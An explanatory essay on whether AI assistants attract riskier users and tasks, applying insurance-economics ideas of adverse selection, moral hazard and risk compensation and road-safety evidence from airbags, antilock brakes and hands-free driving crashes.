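# Whether AI assistance attracts riskier users and riskier uses

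## What does it mean for an assistant to attract risk?

An AI assistant helps a person do something, such as drive a car, write software or make sense of a symptom. People usually judge its safety by asking whether a given person, doing a given task, comes to less harm with the help than without it. That comparison leaves out how help changes who does the task, which tasks people take on and how much care they take. Because of these changes, an assistant can make every existing user safer and still leave more people hurt in total. It can also reduce the number of people hurt while attracting riskier users, because those users had worse options before. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from economists, who encountered it in insurance, and road-safety researchers, who encountered it with seat belts, antilock brakes and street lights.

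Early on March 3, 2024, a driver who had been drinking was heading up Interstate 95 in Philadelphia in a Ford running BlueCruise, a hands-free form of partial automation that steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. The Ford hit a stationary car at 72 mph, and two people died. The next two examples, from coding and health, are hypothetical. A shop owner who has never programmed asks a coding assistant for a booking site and puts it online with customers' card details in it, unable to tell whether the code protects them. A man with chest pains that come and go describes them to a chatbot, finds the answer reassuring and puts off seeing a doctor.

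### Three channels

Cases like these can arise from selection, task expansion or reduced care. Selection means that the people who adopt an assistant differ in risk from those who don't, which can happen without anyone changing their behavior. Task expansion means that people attempt things with the assistant that they would not have attempted without it. Reduced care means that people do what they did before, but less carefully.

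The shop owner's booking site is task expansion, but the Philadelphia crash is harder to classify. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crash to alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone. It traced the distraction to "overreliance on and misuse of" the hands-free system. Overreliance while driving is reduced care. If the driver set out only because the car could do most of the driving, the trip was also task expansion. And if people who expect to drive after drinking want such cars more than others do, selection adds to the number of these crashes. The difference matters to the deployer (the organisation that offers an AI system to its users, whether or not it built the system) because the remedies differ. For example, a reminder to watch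 the road does little to stop someone from driving after drinking.

A single safety measure can trigger all three channels. Bjørnskau and Fosser (1996) measured drivers' speed and attention on a stretch of the E-18 in Norway before and after lighting was installed, with an unlit section as a control. With the lights on, drivers went a little faster and paid less attention, and more women and elderly people seemed to be driving in the dark. That last change is selection when we consider who uses the road, and task expansion when we consider a pensioner who used to stay at home after sunset. One channel can also hide another. If the new night drivers are slower than the regulars, the average speed can stay the same while the regulars speed up.

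### Riskier users, or more careful ones

The standard account of selection comes from insurance. At a given price, a policy is worth more to someone who expects to claim on it, so buyers may be riskier than non-buyers in ways the insurer cannot see. This is adverse selection, in which people at higher risk are more likely to take up a product. Studies of car safety also call it adverse recruitment.

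People also buy insurance for reasons other than their own risk. Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection and Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, describe the American market for long-term care insurance, where people who thought they would probably need care were more likely to buy a policy. So were people who wore seat belts and got flu shots, and these cautious buyers were less likely to need care later. The two groups offset each other, so the insured were no more likely to use care than the uninsured. When a product attracts careful people, this is called advantageous selection. In data from an Israeli car insurer, by contrast, adverse selection was strong, and the customers who most disliked risk tended to be riskier.

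So we can't assume in general that an AI assistant will attract either riskier or safer users. A nervous driver might buy a lane-keeping system as a precaution, and a bored one might buy the same system so they can look at their phone.

Selection can also depend on how much protection or help would change a person's conduct. Employees of the aluminium company Alcoa used more medical care when their insurance covered more of it, and those whose use rose most with coverage were also more likely to choose generous coverage. Einav and Finkelstein call this "selection on moral hazard". The equivalent for an assistant would be that the people whose caution drops most when they have help are also the keenest to get it.

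### Less care, by choice or by lapse

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone or something else bears part of the consequences of a bad outcome. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a review of the road-safety literature, explains that it arises in insurance because the insurer pays for the crash and cannot observe how carefully the customer drives. An AI assistant creates moral hazard only if it shifts some of the consequences away from the user, for instance because the deployer promises to pay for mistakes, or because people blame the software instead of the person who relied on it. Often the consequences already fell on other people, as with the shop owner's customers, who would suffer from a leak of their card details whoever had written the code.

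Behavioural adaptation is a wider term for any change in what people do in response to a new aid. Strictly, Vrolix notes, it includes changes for the better, although researchers mostly focus on harmful ones. Some writers include only harmful changes in the definition. *Behavioural Adaptation*, a page on the Canadian road-safety site Brain on Board, reserves the term for unintended behaviour that makes the roads less safe. Its possible examples are driving faster in bad weather because the car has traction control and driving while impaired because it has a lane-departure warning. The neutral definition is more useful because it lets us judge from the evidence whether a change helps or harms. It also covers a driver who hears the lane-departure warning twice in an hour and pulls over for coffee.

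When the adaptation uses up some or all of a safety gain, it is risk compensation, or in economists' language offsetting behaviour. Vrolix's example is an airbag that engineers expect to cut the risk of injury in a crash by 25%. If drivers respond by going faster, the fall in deaths will be smaller than the engineers' figure. Suppose it is 15%: compensation has then eaten two fifths of the gain, and the drivers are still safer than before. They have also got something for it, namely a shorter journey, which is why economists do not regard the response as irrational. Some have stretched the idea well beyond speed. One extension that Vrolix cites counts driving when tired or drunk, going out in hazardous weather and letting teenagers take the car, so that "compensation" comes to include new trips and new drivers as well as less careful driving. (Why people compensate for some aids and ignore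 others is a question for theory.)

Automation complacency looks similar from the outside, but it is a lapse of attention in which a person who is supposed to be supervising an automated system fails to watch it properly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental research, found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A crash in San Antonio, a week before the one in Philadelphia, has some of these features. A driver with BlueCruise engaged hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph. Police saw no sign of intoxication. NTSB investigators recovered data from the camera that tracks the driver's gaze, which showed that he had looked through the windshield for at most 0.4 of the last five seconds. He spent the rest looking mainly at the console, where directions to a charging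 station would have appeared. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

If that was his honest impression, he had not knowingly accepted a danger. A driver who speeds because the brakes are good accepts risk in order to arrive earlier, but a driver who fails to notice a stopped car gains nothing from the risk. The distinction is not always clear. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that in October 2026 a sober 22-year-old told police he had been asleep, with his Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature on, when the car ran into a patrol car and injured two officers. People don't choose to fall asleep at the wheel, but they do choose to set out tired, and may do so more readily in a car that steers.

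### Adding up the harm

All of this fits into one piece of bookkeeping. Sort the uses of a system by kind of user and kind of task, and write

*total harm* = Σ (*number of uses* × *harm per use*)

where the sum runs over every combination of user and task. Harm per use is the expected harm from one use of the system by that kind of user for that task, and it should include harm to other people. Selection and task expansion change the numbers of uses. Reduced care raises the harm per use, and the assistance itself, if it is any good, lowers it. A trial that gives the same tasks to the same people, with and without the assistant, can detect only a change in harm per use. (Estimating these quantities for a real system is a separate and harder job.)

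Suppose that 1,000 people attempt a task unaided and 2% of the attempts end in harm, which makes 20 harms. An assistant then halves the risk for these people to 1%, so their harms fall to 10. But it also attracts 500 less skilled newcomers, who come to harm 4% of the time even with help, which adds 20 harms. The total rises from 20 to 30, although every original user is safer. The average rate is still 2%, because the 30 harms are now spread over 1,500 people. A deployer who tracked only the average rate, or only the original users, would miss the increase in total harm.

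Harms among the original users fall by 10, and 250 newcomers with a 4% rate of harm would add 10. Total harm therefore rises only if more than 250 newcomers arrive.

Something close to this happened in surgery. Around 1990 hospitals began to remove gallbladders by keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, which was safer than the open operation. *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994) used discharge records from all 54 of the state's acute care hospitals. It found that the share of gallbladder operations that ended in death fell by a third, from 0.84% in 1989 to 0.56% in 1992, while the rate of operations rose by 28% over roughly the same period. Together these changes imply a fall in deaths of about 14%, which was not statistically significant, so the extra operations offset more than half of the improvement. Part of the fall in the death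 rate may reflect healthier patients, since those who had keyhole surgery tended to be younger and less likely to have an acutely inflamed gallbladder, but keyhole surgery kept a large advantage after statistical adjustment.

### Compared with what?

The example does not show that the assistant did damage, because comparing 20 harms with 30 assumes that the 500 newcomers would otherwise have come to no harm. That may be true of the shop owner, who might have gone on taking bookings by telephone without a coding assistant, but it is unlikely to be true of people with chest pain, who have the pain whether or not they consult a chatbot. Judging the assistant's effect requires a counterfactual, which is what the same person would have done had the assistant not existed.

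| What the 500 newcomers would otherwise do | Harms without the assistant | Harms with it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the task alone, at no risk | 20 | 30 |
| Hire a professional, at 0.5% harm | 22.5 | 30 |
| Leave a problem untreated, at 6% harm | 50 | 30 |

A rise in the number of risky users does not by itself show that an assistant does harm, because its effect depends on what those users would have done without it. The assistant adds 7.5 harms if the newcomers would have hired a professional, but prevents 20 if they would have left the problem untreated. The users, tasks and assistant are the same in every row, and a deployer's own records would look identical. The assistant breaks even when the alternative has a 2% rate of harm. Real newcomers will be a mixture. If some would have gone to the professional and the rest would have gone untreated, then with these figures the assistant does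 net harm only when the first group is more than about 73% of the total.

Some drunk drivers make the same argument to defend themselves. Electrek's *Tesla driver passes out drunk on Autopilot*, a report on an arrest in Vacaville, California, in March 2026, also mentions another Tesla owner who boasted on video of driving drunk with Full Self-Driving on and argued that the car was a safer driver than he was. It may have been, but his comparison is the right one only if he would otherwise have driven home drunk in an ordinary car rather than called a taxi. The same question applies to the crash in Philadelphia, and no recording from the car can show what the driver would otherwise have done.

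A count of harms also leaves out the reasons people attempt things. Gallbladder patients want relief from pain, and elderly Norwegians who drive on lit roads want to go somewhere in the evening. In the first row of the table, 500 additional attempts lead to 10 additional harms, so the attempts are worth having if the benefit of one attempt is more than a fiftieth of the damage from one harm. Some tasks easily meet this condition. The comparison is less persuasive when the user gets the benefit and somebody else suffers the harm. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver using BlueCruise had minor injuries, and the drivers of the two stationary cars died.

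## Why would help make people take more risk, and when would it not?

### Riskier people may want the help more

The theory of adverse selection begins with *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which describes a market for second-hand cars in which the owner knows whether a car is good and the buyer does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell for the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw as well.

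Akerlof gave an example in which this process leaves no market. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price *p*, only owners whose cars have a quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality on sale is *p*/2. A buyer who pays *p* therefore expects a car worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*. This is less than the buyer pays, whatever the price, so nobody trades.

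In insurance, the customers have private knowledge of their own risk. Akerlof used this to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. Insurers could have raised the price to match the risk, but he argued that a higher price drives away the healthier customers first, leaving those most certain to need the insurance.

This spiral happens because the insurer passes its costs on to customers. A deployer that charges everyone the same fee and doesn't pay for accidents has no such costs to pass on, so its prices need not spiral. But a higher fee, an identity check or a tedious warning will still drive away the people who wanted the assistant least, and if riskier people want it more, the remaining users will be riskier on average.

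In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) let insurers vary the amount of cover as well as the price. Suppose half the customers have a 1% chance of losing $10,000, the other half have a 5% chance, and insurers can't tell which are which. An insurer that covers everyone in full breaks even at a premium of $300. A rival then offers $8,000 of cover for $240. A low-risk customer who switches saves $60 and gives up cover worth $20 on average. A high-risk customer would give up cover worth $100 for the same saving, so stays with the first insurer. The rival makes a profit, while the first insurer collects $300 each from customers who now cost it an average of $500.

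A single contract for everybody cannot survive this kind of competition. If the market settles, high-risk people buy full cover at a price that reflects their risk, and low-risk people buy cheap cover that is too limited to attract high-risk people. The low-risk people are worse off than they would be without the high-risk people, who gain nothing from this. Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that the market may never settle when there are few high-risk customers. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later showed that it always settles when insurers and customers can choose what information to disclose.

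This selection can happen even if people don't know exactly how dangerous they are. Rothschild and Stiglitz imagine that some customers occasionally drink too much, and that each knows drinking causes accidents but not how much it affects them personally. People with different risks only need to differ in some trait that also affects what they buy. A man who likes to drink in the evening may be drawn to a car that steers itself, even if he doesn't think of himself as a bad risk.

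### Or careful people may

Marginal Revolution's *Advantageous Selection* (2026), an economics blog post, discusses whether we should worry about a driver who isn't wearing a seat belt. He has an incentive to drive more carefully than a belted driver, since a crash would hurt him more, but someone who skips the belt probably takes other risks too. Most readers thought we should worry, and the post also argues that this selection effect outweighs the incentive here. If so, the person with the least protection is the riskiest, the opposite of what adverse selection predicts.

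The economist David Hemenway described this pattern in 1990 and called it propitious selection. In his account, people who dislike risk tend to dislike it everywhere, so they take precautions and also buy insurance, while risk-seekers tend to do neither. Hemenway (1992), in *Propitious Selection in Insurance*, added survey evidence that drivers with liability cover were less likely to drink and drive. *Sources of Advantageous Selection* points out that any private information, not just taste for risk, can cause the pattern if it goes with more insurance and less risk. Skill could have this effect with a coding assistant if experienced programmers are keener on it than beginners, because they know what to ask for, and are also less likely to put insecure code online.

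Reckless people may still join later. In de Meza and Webb's model (*Advantageous Selection in Insurance Markets*, 2001), they have little interest in insurance itself, but careful customers keep premiums so low that the reckless buy it anyway. A tax on insurance would then drive them out and could make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

The two kinds of selection therefore have opposite implications for marginal users, who take up a system only because its price, reach, ability or reputation recently changed. Under adverse selection, the riskiest people sign up first, so a deployer that makes a paid assistant free should expect the newcomers to be safer than its existing users. Under advantageous selection, the newcomers will be riskier, so the deployer should expect a worse safety record than it had with early adopters.

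Careful buyers may also become less careful once they have cover. De Donder and Hindriks (2006), in *Adverse selection, moral hazard and propitious selection*, modelled a market in which people who dislike risk take more care than others with the same cover, and will also pay more for cover. They end up with more cover than less cautious people, which gives them less reason to be careful. In some versions of the model, they become the riskier group.

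### Spending a safety gain

The standard economic model of how protection changes behaviour comes from Sam Peltzman, who studied American car-safety regulation in the 1970s. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) explain it in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. A driver wants both safety and "driving intensity", which includes speeding, following other cars closely and taking chances at intersections, but more of one means less of the other. An airbag reduces the risk of injury at any given speed. The driver can keep to the old speed and get the full gain in safety, speed up until the risk is back where it started, or choose a speed in between. The driver could even go faster still and end up less safe than before.

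A rational person can respond to a safety device by becoming less safe. Drivers accept some risk in order to go faster, and if a device lowers the risk at each speed, some may speed up so much that their total risk rises. Similarly, if air fares halve, one traveller may take the usual trip and keep the savings, while another starts flying every month and spends more in total.

The result depends on what the driver wants, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the driver's expected harm at speed *s* is *ks*², the value of going at that speed is *V*(*s*), and the driver chooses the speed that maximizes *V*(*s*) − *ks*². At that speed, the value of going slightly faster equals the additional harm, so *V*′(*s*) = 2*ks* and the expected harm is *sV*′(*s*)/2. Now suppose a device cuts *k* by 20%.

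A driver who cares only about journey time has *V*(*s*) = −*c*/*s*, where *c* is how much the driver values time. Each further increase in speed saves fewer minutes, so this driver goes about 8% faster and suffers about 7% less harm. For a driver who enjoys every additional mile per hour as much as the last, *V*(*s*) is proportional to *s*. That driver goes 25% faster and suffers 25% more harm. Both respond rationally to the same device, and we can't tell from the theory which kind of driver is more common.

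Neither driver accounts for harm to pedestrians, whom an airbag does not protect. If that harm also rises with the square of speed, even the driver who cares only about journey time increases it by 16%.

Peltzman thought American accident figures showed a shift of this kind, from drivers to pedestrians. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he judged the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" after regulation. He later called the study "primitive" in an interview with Chris Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and said he would tell an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He added that his critics accept the basic theory and argue only about the size of the response.

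One critic, Leonard Evans, went further in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) and doubted that drivers weigh minutes against injuries at all. He found it hard to imagine a drunk driver deliberately speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45, and he cited a survey in Kuwait in which 30% of the people in cars had no particular destination and were only keeping cool in the air conditioning. This is a good objection to treating saved time as the only benefit of speed. It is a weaker objection to the wider idea that drivers trade safety for some benefit, because that benefit can be pleasure or relaxation. Evans himself expected drivers to use better brakes for those purposes.

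### From the engineers' estimate to the actual result

Evans proposed a formula that describes people's response without assuming a reason for it:

*actual change* = (1 + *f*) × *engineered change*

The engineered change is the change in harm we would expect if everyone behaved as before, and *f* measures the feedback from behaviour. The table applies the formula to a measure that engineers expect to cut harm by 20%, and gives an example of each kind of response from Evans's survey of the road-safety literature. The examples illustrate ranges of *f* because the data were too uncertain for exact values.

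| *f* | What happens to an expected 20% cut in harm | Example of this kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% cut | Possibly the 1974 US speed limit, if drivers also slowed down on other roads |
| 0 | 20% cut | Laws requiring seat belts (approximately) |
| −0.5 | 10% cut | Studded tyres in Sweden |
| −1 | No change | Traffic signals, which changed the types of crash but not the total |
| −1.5 | 10% rise | Painted pedestrian crossings |

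Evans and a colleague asked drivers waiting at a junction to judge the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. Giving the waiting car better acceleration added 0.50 seconds to the safety margin, but drivers then accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which used up about three quarters of the gain.

A five-year American study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted crossings found that cars hit about twice as many pedestrians on the painted ones, relative to the number of people crossing. Evans thought the paint made pedestrians feel secure but did not make drivers more careful. But selection could explain part of the gap if children and frail people prefer painted crossings.

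Task expansion adds injuries without making any one task more dangerous, so *f* will be lower when we count total injuries than when we count injuries per task.

### Is there a fixed level of risk?

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis. As Vrolix describes it, people have a target level of risk and continually adjust what they do so that the danger they perceive matches it. In Evans's terms, *f* is −1 in the long run for any measure that doesn't change the target. Better roads and cars would then bring no lasting reduction in accidents. Only measures that change how much risk people want, such as rewards for drivers who don't crash, would work.

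Supporters of the theory cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, and within a year accident rates had returned to their previous levels. Wilde argues that drivers perceived more danger and compensated until they got used to the change. But we would expect the same pattern even if drivers had no target. Driving on the unfamiliar side is dangerous and frightening at first, and as people learn to do it, both the added danger and the added care wear off.

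The evidence against a fixed target is strong. Evans pointed out that deaths per mile were more than nine times as high on some rural American roads as on urban interstates, and more than ten times as high nationwide in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde's target is a level of risk per hour, but no reasonable conversion from miles to hours removes differences of that size. The theory is also hard to test. Vrolix notes that it does not explain how people set their targets or how a researcher could measure them. A defender can therefore explain any lasting improvement by saying that the target must have moved.

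Evans allowed that drivers might keep their feeling of safety constant, so that a belted driver on a modern freeway feels about as safe as someone on a country road did in 1920. That is a much weaker claim than saying their actual risk stays constant, because two people can feel equally safe while one is in far more danger.

### When people compensate

If *f* varies so much, it would help to predict when it will be large. In a lecture on injury prevention published in 2000, James Hedlund gave four conditions for compensation, which Vrolix summarises. People must notice the safety measure, be affected by it, have a motive to change what they do, and be free to change it. If any of these is missing, Hedlund expected little or no compensation.

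The first condition fits Evans's survey, which found no measurable response to any change that road users could not see, such as steel beams inside car doors. The second helps explain why drivers react more to a device that prevents crashes than to one that makes crashes less severe. They feel the effect of better brakes on every trip but notice the effect of an airbag only in a crash.

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, reported a result that fits Hedlund's conditions less well. Participants wore what they were told was an eye tracker, mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking, although they faced no danger that a helmet could reduce and nobody had presented it as protection. If the effect is general, people can respond to protection without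 consciously noticing it. A laboratory score is very different from a decision in traffic, though, and Hedlund's conditions remain a useful guide.

People know when they are using a chat assistant, but its safeguards and error rate are much harder to see. If a deployer makes the answers more accurate without announcing it, users may not change their behaviour until they hear about the improvement, and until then riskier use won't offset most of the gain. Users may also take more risk because they believe they have protection that they don't. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* considers what might happen if internet platforms announced that they screened users for illness. Some people might put off seeing a doctor because they assumed the platform would alert them, even if they had never searched for anything that could reveal the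 problem.

An assistant makes tasks easier, but its users get much better feedback about the ease than about the danger. The shop owner in the earlier example can see at once that the booking site takes bookings, but may never find out that strangers can read the card details. In a model by the researcher Klebelsberg, which Vrolix also describes, danger increases when something raises people's sense of safety more than it raises their actual safety. A fluent answer can do this, because wrong answers are just as fluent as right ones.

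People's motive and freedom to take more risk depend more on the task than on the assistant. The shop owner saves a developer's fee, and the man with chest pain saves a trip to the doctor. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a doctor's diagnosis has less to gain from behaving differently. The shop owner can also publish whatever he likes, while a programmer at a bank may have to wait for a colleague to review the code. So we should expect the same assistant to produce a lot of risk compensation in some uses and hardly any in others.

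Help can also make people more careful. Evans suggested that fastening a seat belt might remind a driver that crashes happen, which would make *f* positive. A chat assistant can give a much more specific reminder. If it tells the shop owner that storing card details is dangerous and that a payment company could handle them instead, he may take a precaution he had never heard of.

### When those who would change most are keenest to join

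Selection and behaviour can also reinforce each other. Einav, Finkelstein, Ryan, Schrimpf and Cullen (2013) found this pattern, called selection on moral hazard, among Alcoa's employees. *Moral hazard and selection for voluntary deductibles* explains that when people choose their deductible, the part of the bill they pay themselves, they may consider how they expect it to change their use of care.

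Peltzman's model suggests why something similar could happen with an assistant. A driver who keeps to the old speed gets only safety from a new safety device. A driver who speeds up could have had the same safety but prefers to trade some of it for speed, and so gets more out of the device and, other things being equal, will pay more for it.

Suppose 1,000 people each have a 2% risk of harm when they do a task unaided. With an assistant, 500 of them stay as careful as before and their risk falls to 1%, while the other 500 relax and their risk rises to 3%. A trial that gave the assistant to a random sample would find no change on average. But if people choose whether to use it, and 400 of those who relax sign up with only 100 of those who stay careful, the 500 users will suffer 13 harms instead of the 10 they would have suffered unaided. The deployer could not have predicted this from users'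 past records, because the two groups were equally risky before they had the assistant.

If the careful people are keener to use the assistance, the effect reverses. With 400 of them and 100 who relax, the users suffer 7 harms instead of 10, and the random trial would again have found no change.

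## How can riskier users be told apart from riskier behaviour?

If an assistant's users come to harm more often than non-users, the assistant may have made them less safe, or they may have been riskier to begin with. The difference between the two groups is a sum:

*observed difference* = *change in users' risk caused by the assistant* + *difference in risk that would exist without it*

The last term is selection. The middle term combines the direct help with any change in what people do, such as taking less care.

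Suppose 4% of drivers without a safety device have an accident each year. If cautious drivers buy the device and then drive less carefully, so that their accident rate rises from 2% to 3%, they still look safer than the non-buyers, although the device has increased their risk. If reckless drivers buy it instead and their rate falls from 6% to 5%, they look more dangerous than the non-buyers, although the device has reduced their risk.

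### The insurance test

Car insurers face the same problem with adverse selection and moral hazard. Chiappori and Salanié (2000) developed a test for whether either is happening. It checks whether people with more cover have more accidents, comparing only customers who look identical to the insurer. Without that restriction, a link could appear simply because young drivers, for example, might crash more and also buy more cover, even though the insurer can see a customer's age and charge for it.

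Cohen and Siegelman (2010), in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, describe two versions of the test. In the first, the researcher uses the insurer's information to predict how much cover each customer buys and how many accidents each has, then checks whether people who bought more cover than predicted also had more accidents than predicted. In the second, the researcher sorts customers into cells by yes-or-no traits, such as whether they live in a city, so that ten traits make 1,024 cells. The researcher then compares the accidents of people with high and low cover within each cell.

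Chiappori and Salanié found no link in French car insurance, but some other studies did. *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection and Learning in Automobile Insurance* (Dionne, Michaud and Dahchour, 2010) lists five studies of car insurance that found a link and two that did not. Some of the disagreement may come from the data. Cohen and Siegelman note that several early studies used less information than the insurer had, so they could have found links that the insurer had already priced in. It also matters whether researchers count accidents or claims. A driver who pays the first $200 of any repair can claim for a $300 dent, while a driver who pays the first $500 cannot, so the first will claim more often even if both drive equally well. But Cohen and Siegelman also argue that there is no single right answer, because selection differs between markets and even between groups of customers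 in one market.

Adverse selection and moral hazard both predict a link between insurance cover and risk, so finding one doesn't show which is responsible. Finding no link doesn't rule out selection or moral hazard either, because if careful people buy more cover and then become less careful, the two effects can cancel.

A deployer of an AI assistant could compare heavy and light users who look alike in its records. A higher rate of harm among the heavy users would be a reason to investigate, but the deployer could not tell from this comparison whether to screen its users or to change how they use the product.

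### Following the same drivers

One way to tell them apart is to watch how people behave when their incentives change. French law, for example, ties each driver's premium to a coefficient that rises by 25% after an accident that was the driver's fault and falls by 5% after a year without one. A first accident raises a €400 premium by €100, and a second raises it by another €125. Because each accident makes the next one more expensive, a driver who responds to the cost should be more careful after a crash. If accidents instead reflected only fixed differences between drivers, those who had just crashed would be more likely than others to crash again.

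There is a complication. A beginner who crashes may also learn that he is a worse driver than he thought, and slow down for that reason. Dionne and colleagues therefore looked for three patterns in a survey that followed French drivers from 1995 to 1997:

- Moral hazard predicts fewer accidents among drivers whose coefficient is higher, after allowing for lasting differences between drivers.
- It also predicts more accidents among drivers who had comprehensive cover the year before.
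- If drivers learn about their own risk faster than the insurer does, those who have an accident should go on to buy more cover, which is how adverse selection develops.

The survey asked about all accidents, including the roughly one in three that drivers never reported to their insurer.

Drivers with under 15 years' experience showed both signs of moral hazard. The effect of earlier cover was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but the evidence for an effect of the coefficient was weaker (p = 0.081). Drivers with under five years' experience also tended to buy more cover after an accident (p = 0.053), which suggests they were learning about their own risk. Drivers with more than 15 years' experience showed none of the three patterns.

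Most French drivers with over 20 years' experience had reached the lowest possible coefficient, where the first accident costs nothing extra. They had less financial incentive to avoid one, so we can't conclude that experienced drivers don't respond to incentives. The evidence of moral hazard among less experienced drivers is reasonable but not overwhelming, and an earlier French study with a less restrictive method found little sign of it.

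Dionne and colleagues also tried their method on simulated drivers whom they had programmed to respond to incentives. When they did not account for lasting differences between these drivers, they no longer found an effect of the coefficient. Bad drivers had both high coefficients and many accidents, which hid how a high coefficient made each of them more careful. So selection can hide a change in behaviour as well as create the appearance of one.

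### Airbags and the company they keep

Airbags make a good test case because they protect people in a crash but don't prevent one. If cars with airbags crash more, either their drivers have changed how they drive or different people are driving them.

In *Are Drivers of Air-Bag-Equipped Cars More Aggressive* (1995), Peterson, Hoffer and Millner argued that drivers had changed their behaviour. According to *Nanny State* (1996), an article on the research in the magazine *Reason*, cars from model years 1989 to 1993 had more injury and collision claims if they had airbags. The researchers also found that drivers with airbags were more likely to be at fault in fatal multi-vehicle accidents in Virginia in 1993. Peterson's explanation was that an airbag let him "drive more aggressively but not face any more risk".

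Hoffer later returned to the question with Harless in *Testing for Offsetting Behavior and Adverse Recruitment Among Drivers of Airbag-Equipped Vehicles* (2003). They pointed out that risky drivers choosing cars with airbags would produce the same figures. They used a database of fatal accidents that included drivers' previous records and what each driver had done to cause the crash. A bad record from before the driver had an airbag points to selection, while a change in driving among people with similar records points to behaviour.

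Researchers who re-examined the injury claims found an explanation in who was driving the cars, rather than in how people respond to airbags. The share of new cars in daily rental service more than doubled while manufacturers were introducing airbags, and people in rental cars were much more likely to drive in seriously dangerous ways. Suppose that rental drivers make three times as many claims as owners. If their share of the cars goes from 10% to 20%, average claims rise by 17%, even though no driver behaves differently. Similarly, a deployer that released a better model in the month it opened free accounts could mistakenly blame the model for a rise in misuse that came from the new users.

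Records of fatal accidents also leave out the crashes that a safety device made survivable, a problem that Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, regard as ruinous for much of the field. For example, a certain car model might be involved in 200 fatal two-car crashes, with its driver at fault in 100 of them. The model's driver might be the only person killed in 30 of those 100 crashes, and in 70 of the 100 where the other driver was at fault. An airbag that saves a fifth of these drivers would remove 6 crashes of the first kind and 14 of the second from the records. The share of crashes in which the model's drivers were at fault would then rise from 50% to 52% (94 of 180), although they hadn't changed how they drive. This distortion is small, but many of the effects that researchers look for are also small.

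Following people who change cars avoids some of these problems. *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety* (Hoy, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used about 2.4 million observations from Taiwanese insurance records for 2011 and 2012, and counted only claims for injuries to people outside the car. Across the whole sample, cars with airbags in both the front and the back had fewer such claims, the reverse of the American pattern. This suggests that careful people bought these cars.

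The researchers then looked at 17,002 owners who had switched vehicles. Those who moved to a car with fewer airbags were less likely to go from no claims to at least one, which fits the idea that people drive more carefully when they have less protection. If that idea is right, owners who gained airbags should have become more likely to make a claim, but they showed no significant change, so this is only modest support for it.

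The method also assumes that nothing else about the owners changed between the two years. People often replace a car because their lives have changed. New parents may want more airbags and also start driving more gently, which would hide risk compensation. An owner who wrote off the old car in a crash will probably have fewer claims the next year, whatever the new car is like.

### Antilock brakes in Munich and America

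Antilock brakes let a driver steer while braking hard by keeping the wheels turning, and they did very well on test tracks. Wilde's risk homeostasis theory predicted that they would not reduce accidents in ordinary traffic. Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested this prediction in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without the brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Since the drivers did not choose their cabs, any systematic difference between the groups had to come from the brakes or from how drivers responded to them.

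Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups crashed equally often but had different types of crash. The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they seemed to prevent, so the brakes probably reduced harm without reducing the number of crashes. This is a problem for a theory that predicts no lasting benefit.

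Random assignment removed selection, but it could not separate the effect of the brakes from the effect of drivers' response to them. Equal crash rates would be just as likely if the brakes were less useful in Munich traffic than on a test track. Researchers need to observe how people drive to show compensation. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* also draws on data from 1985 and 1986 about drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes, and identifies six ways in which they compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer. This evidence makes compensation a more convincing explanation than the accident figures alone could.

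In America, Evans compared seven General Motors models that had no antilock brakes in 1991 and had them as standard equipment in 1992. Buyers got the brakes with the car whether or not they wanted them, which leaves less room for selection than when the brakes are an optional extra. He estimated the following changes in relative risk, using crashes in five states:

| Type of crash | Change with antilock brakes | Standard error (percentage points) |
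|---|---|---|
| Any crash on a wet road, relative to dry roads | 10% lower | 3 |
| Hitting a pedestrian, relative to other crashes | 22% lower | 11 |
| Rolling over, relative to other crashes | 39% higher | 16 |
| Hitting the car in front on a wet road | 32% lower | 8 |
| Being hit from behind on a wet road | 30% higher | 14 |

The last two rows show why we shouldn't assume that carelessness causes every added crash. A car that stops in a shorter distance is less likely to hit the car in front but more likely to surprise the driver behind, even if nobody takes more risk.

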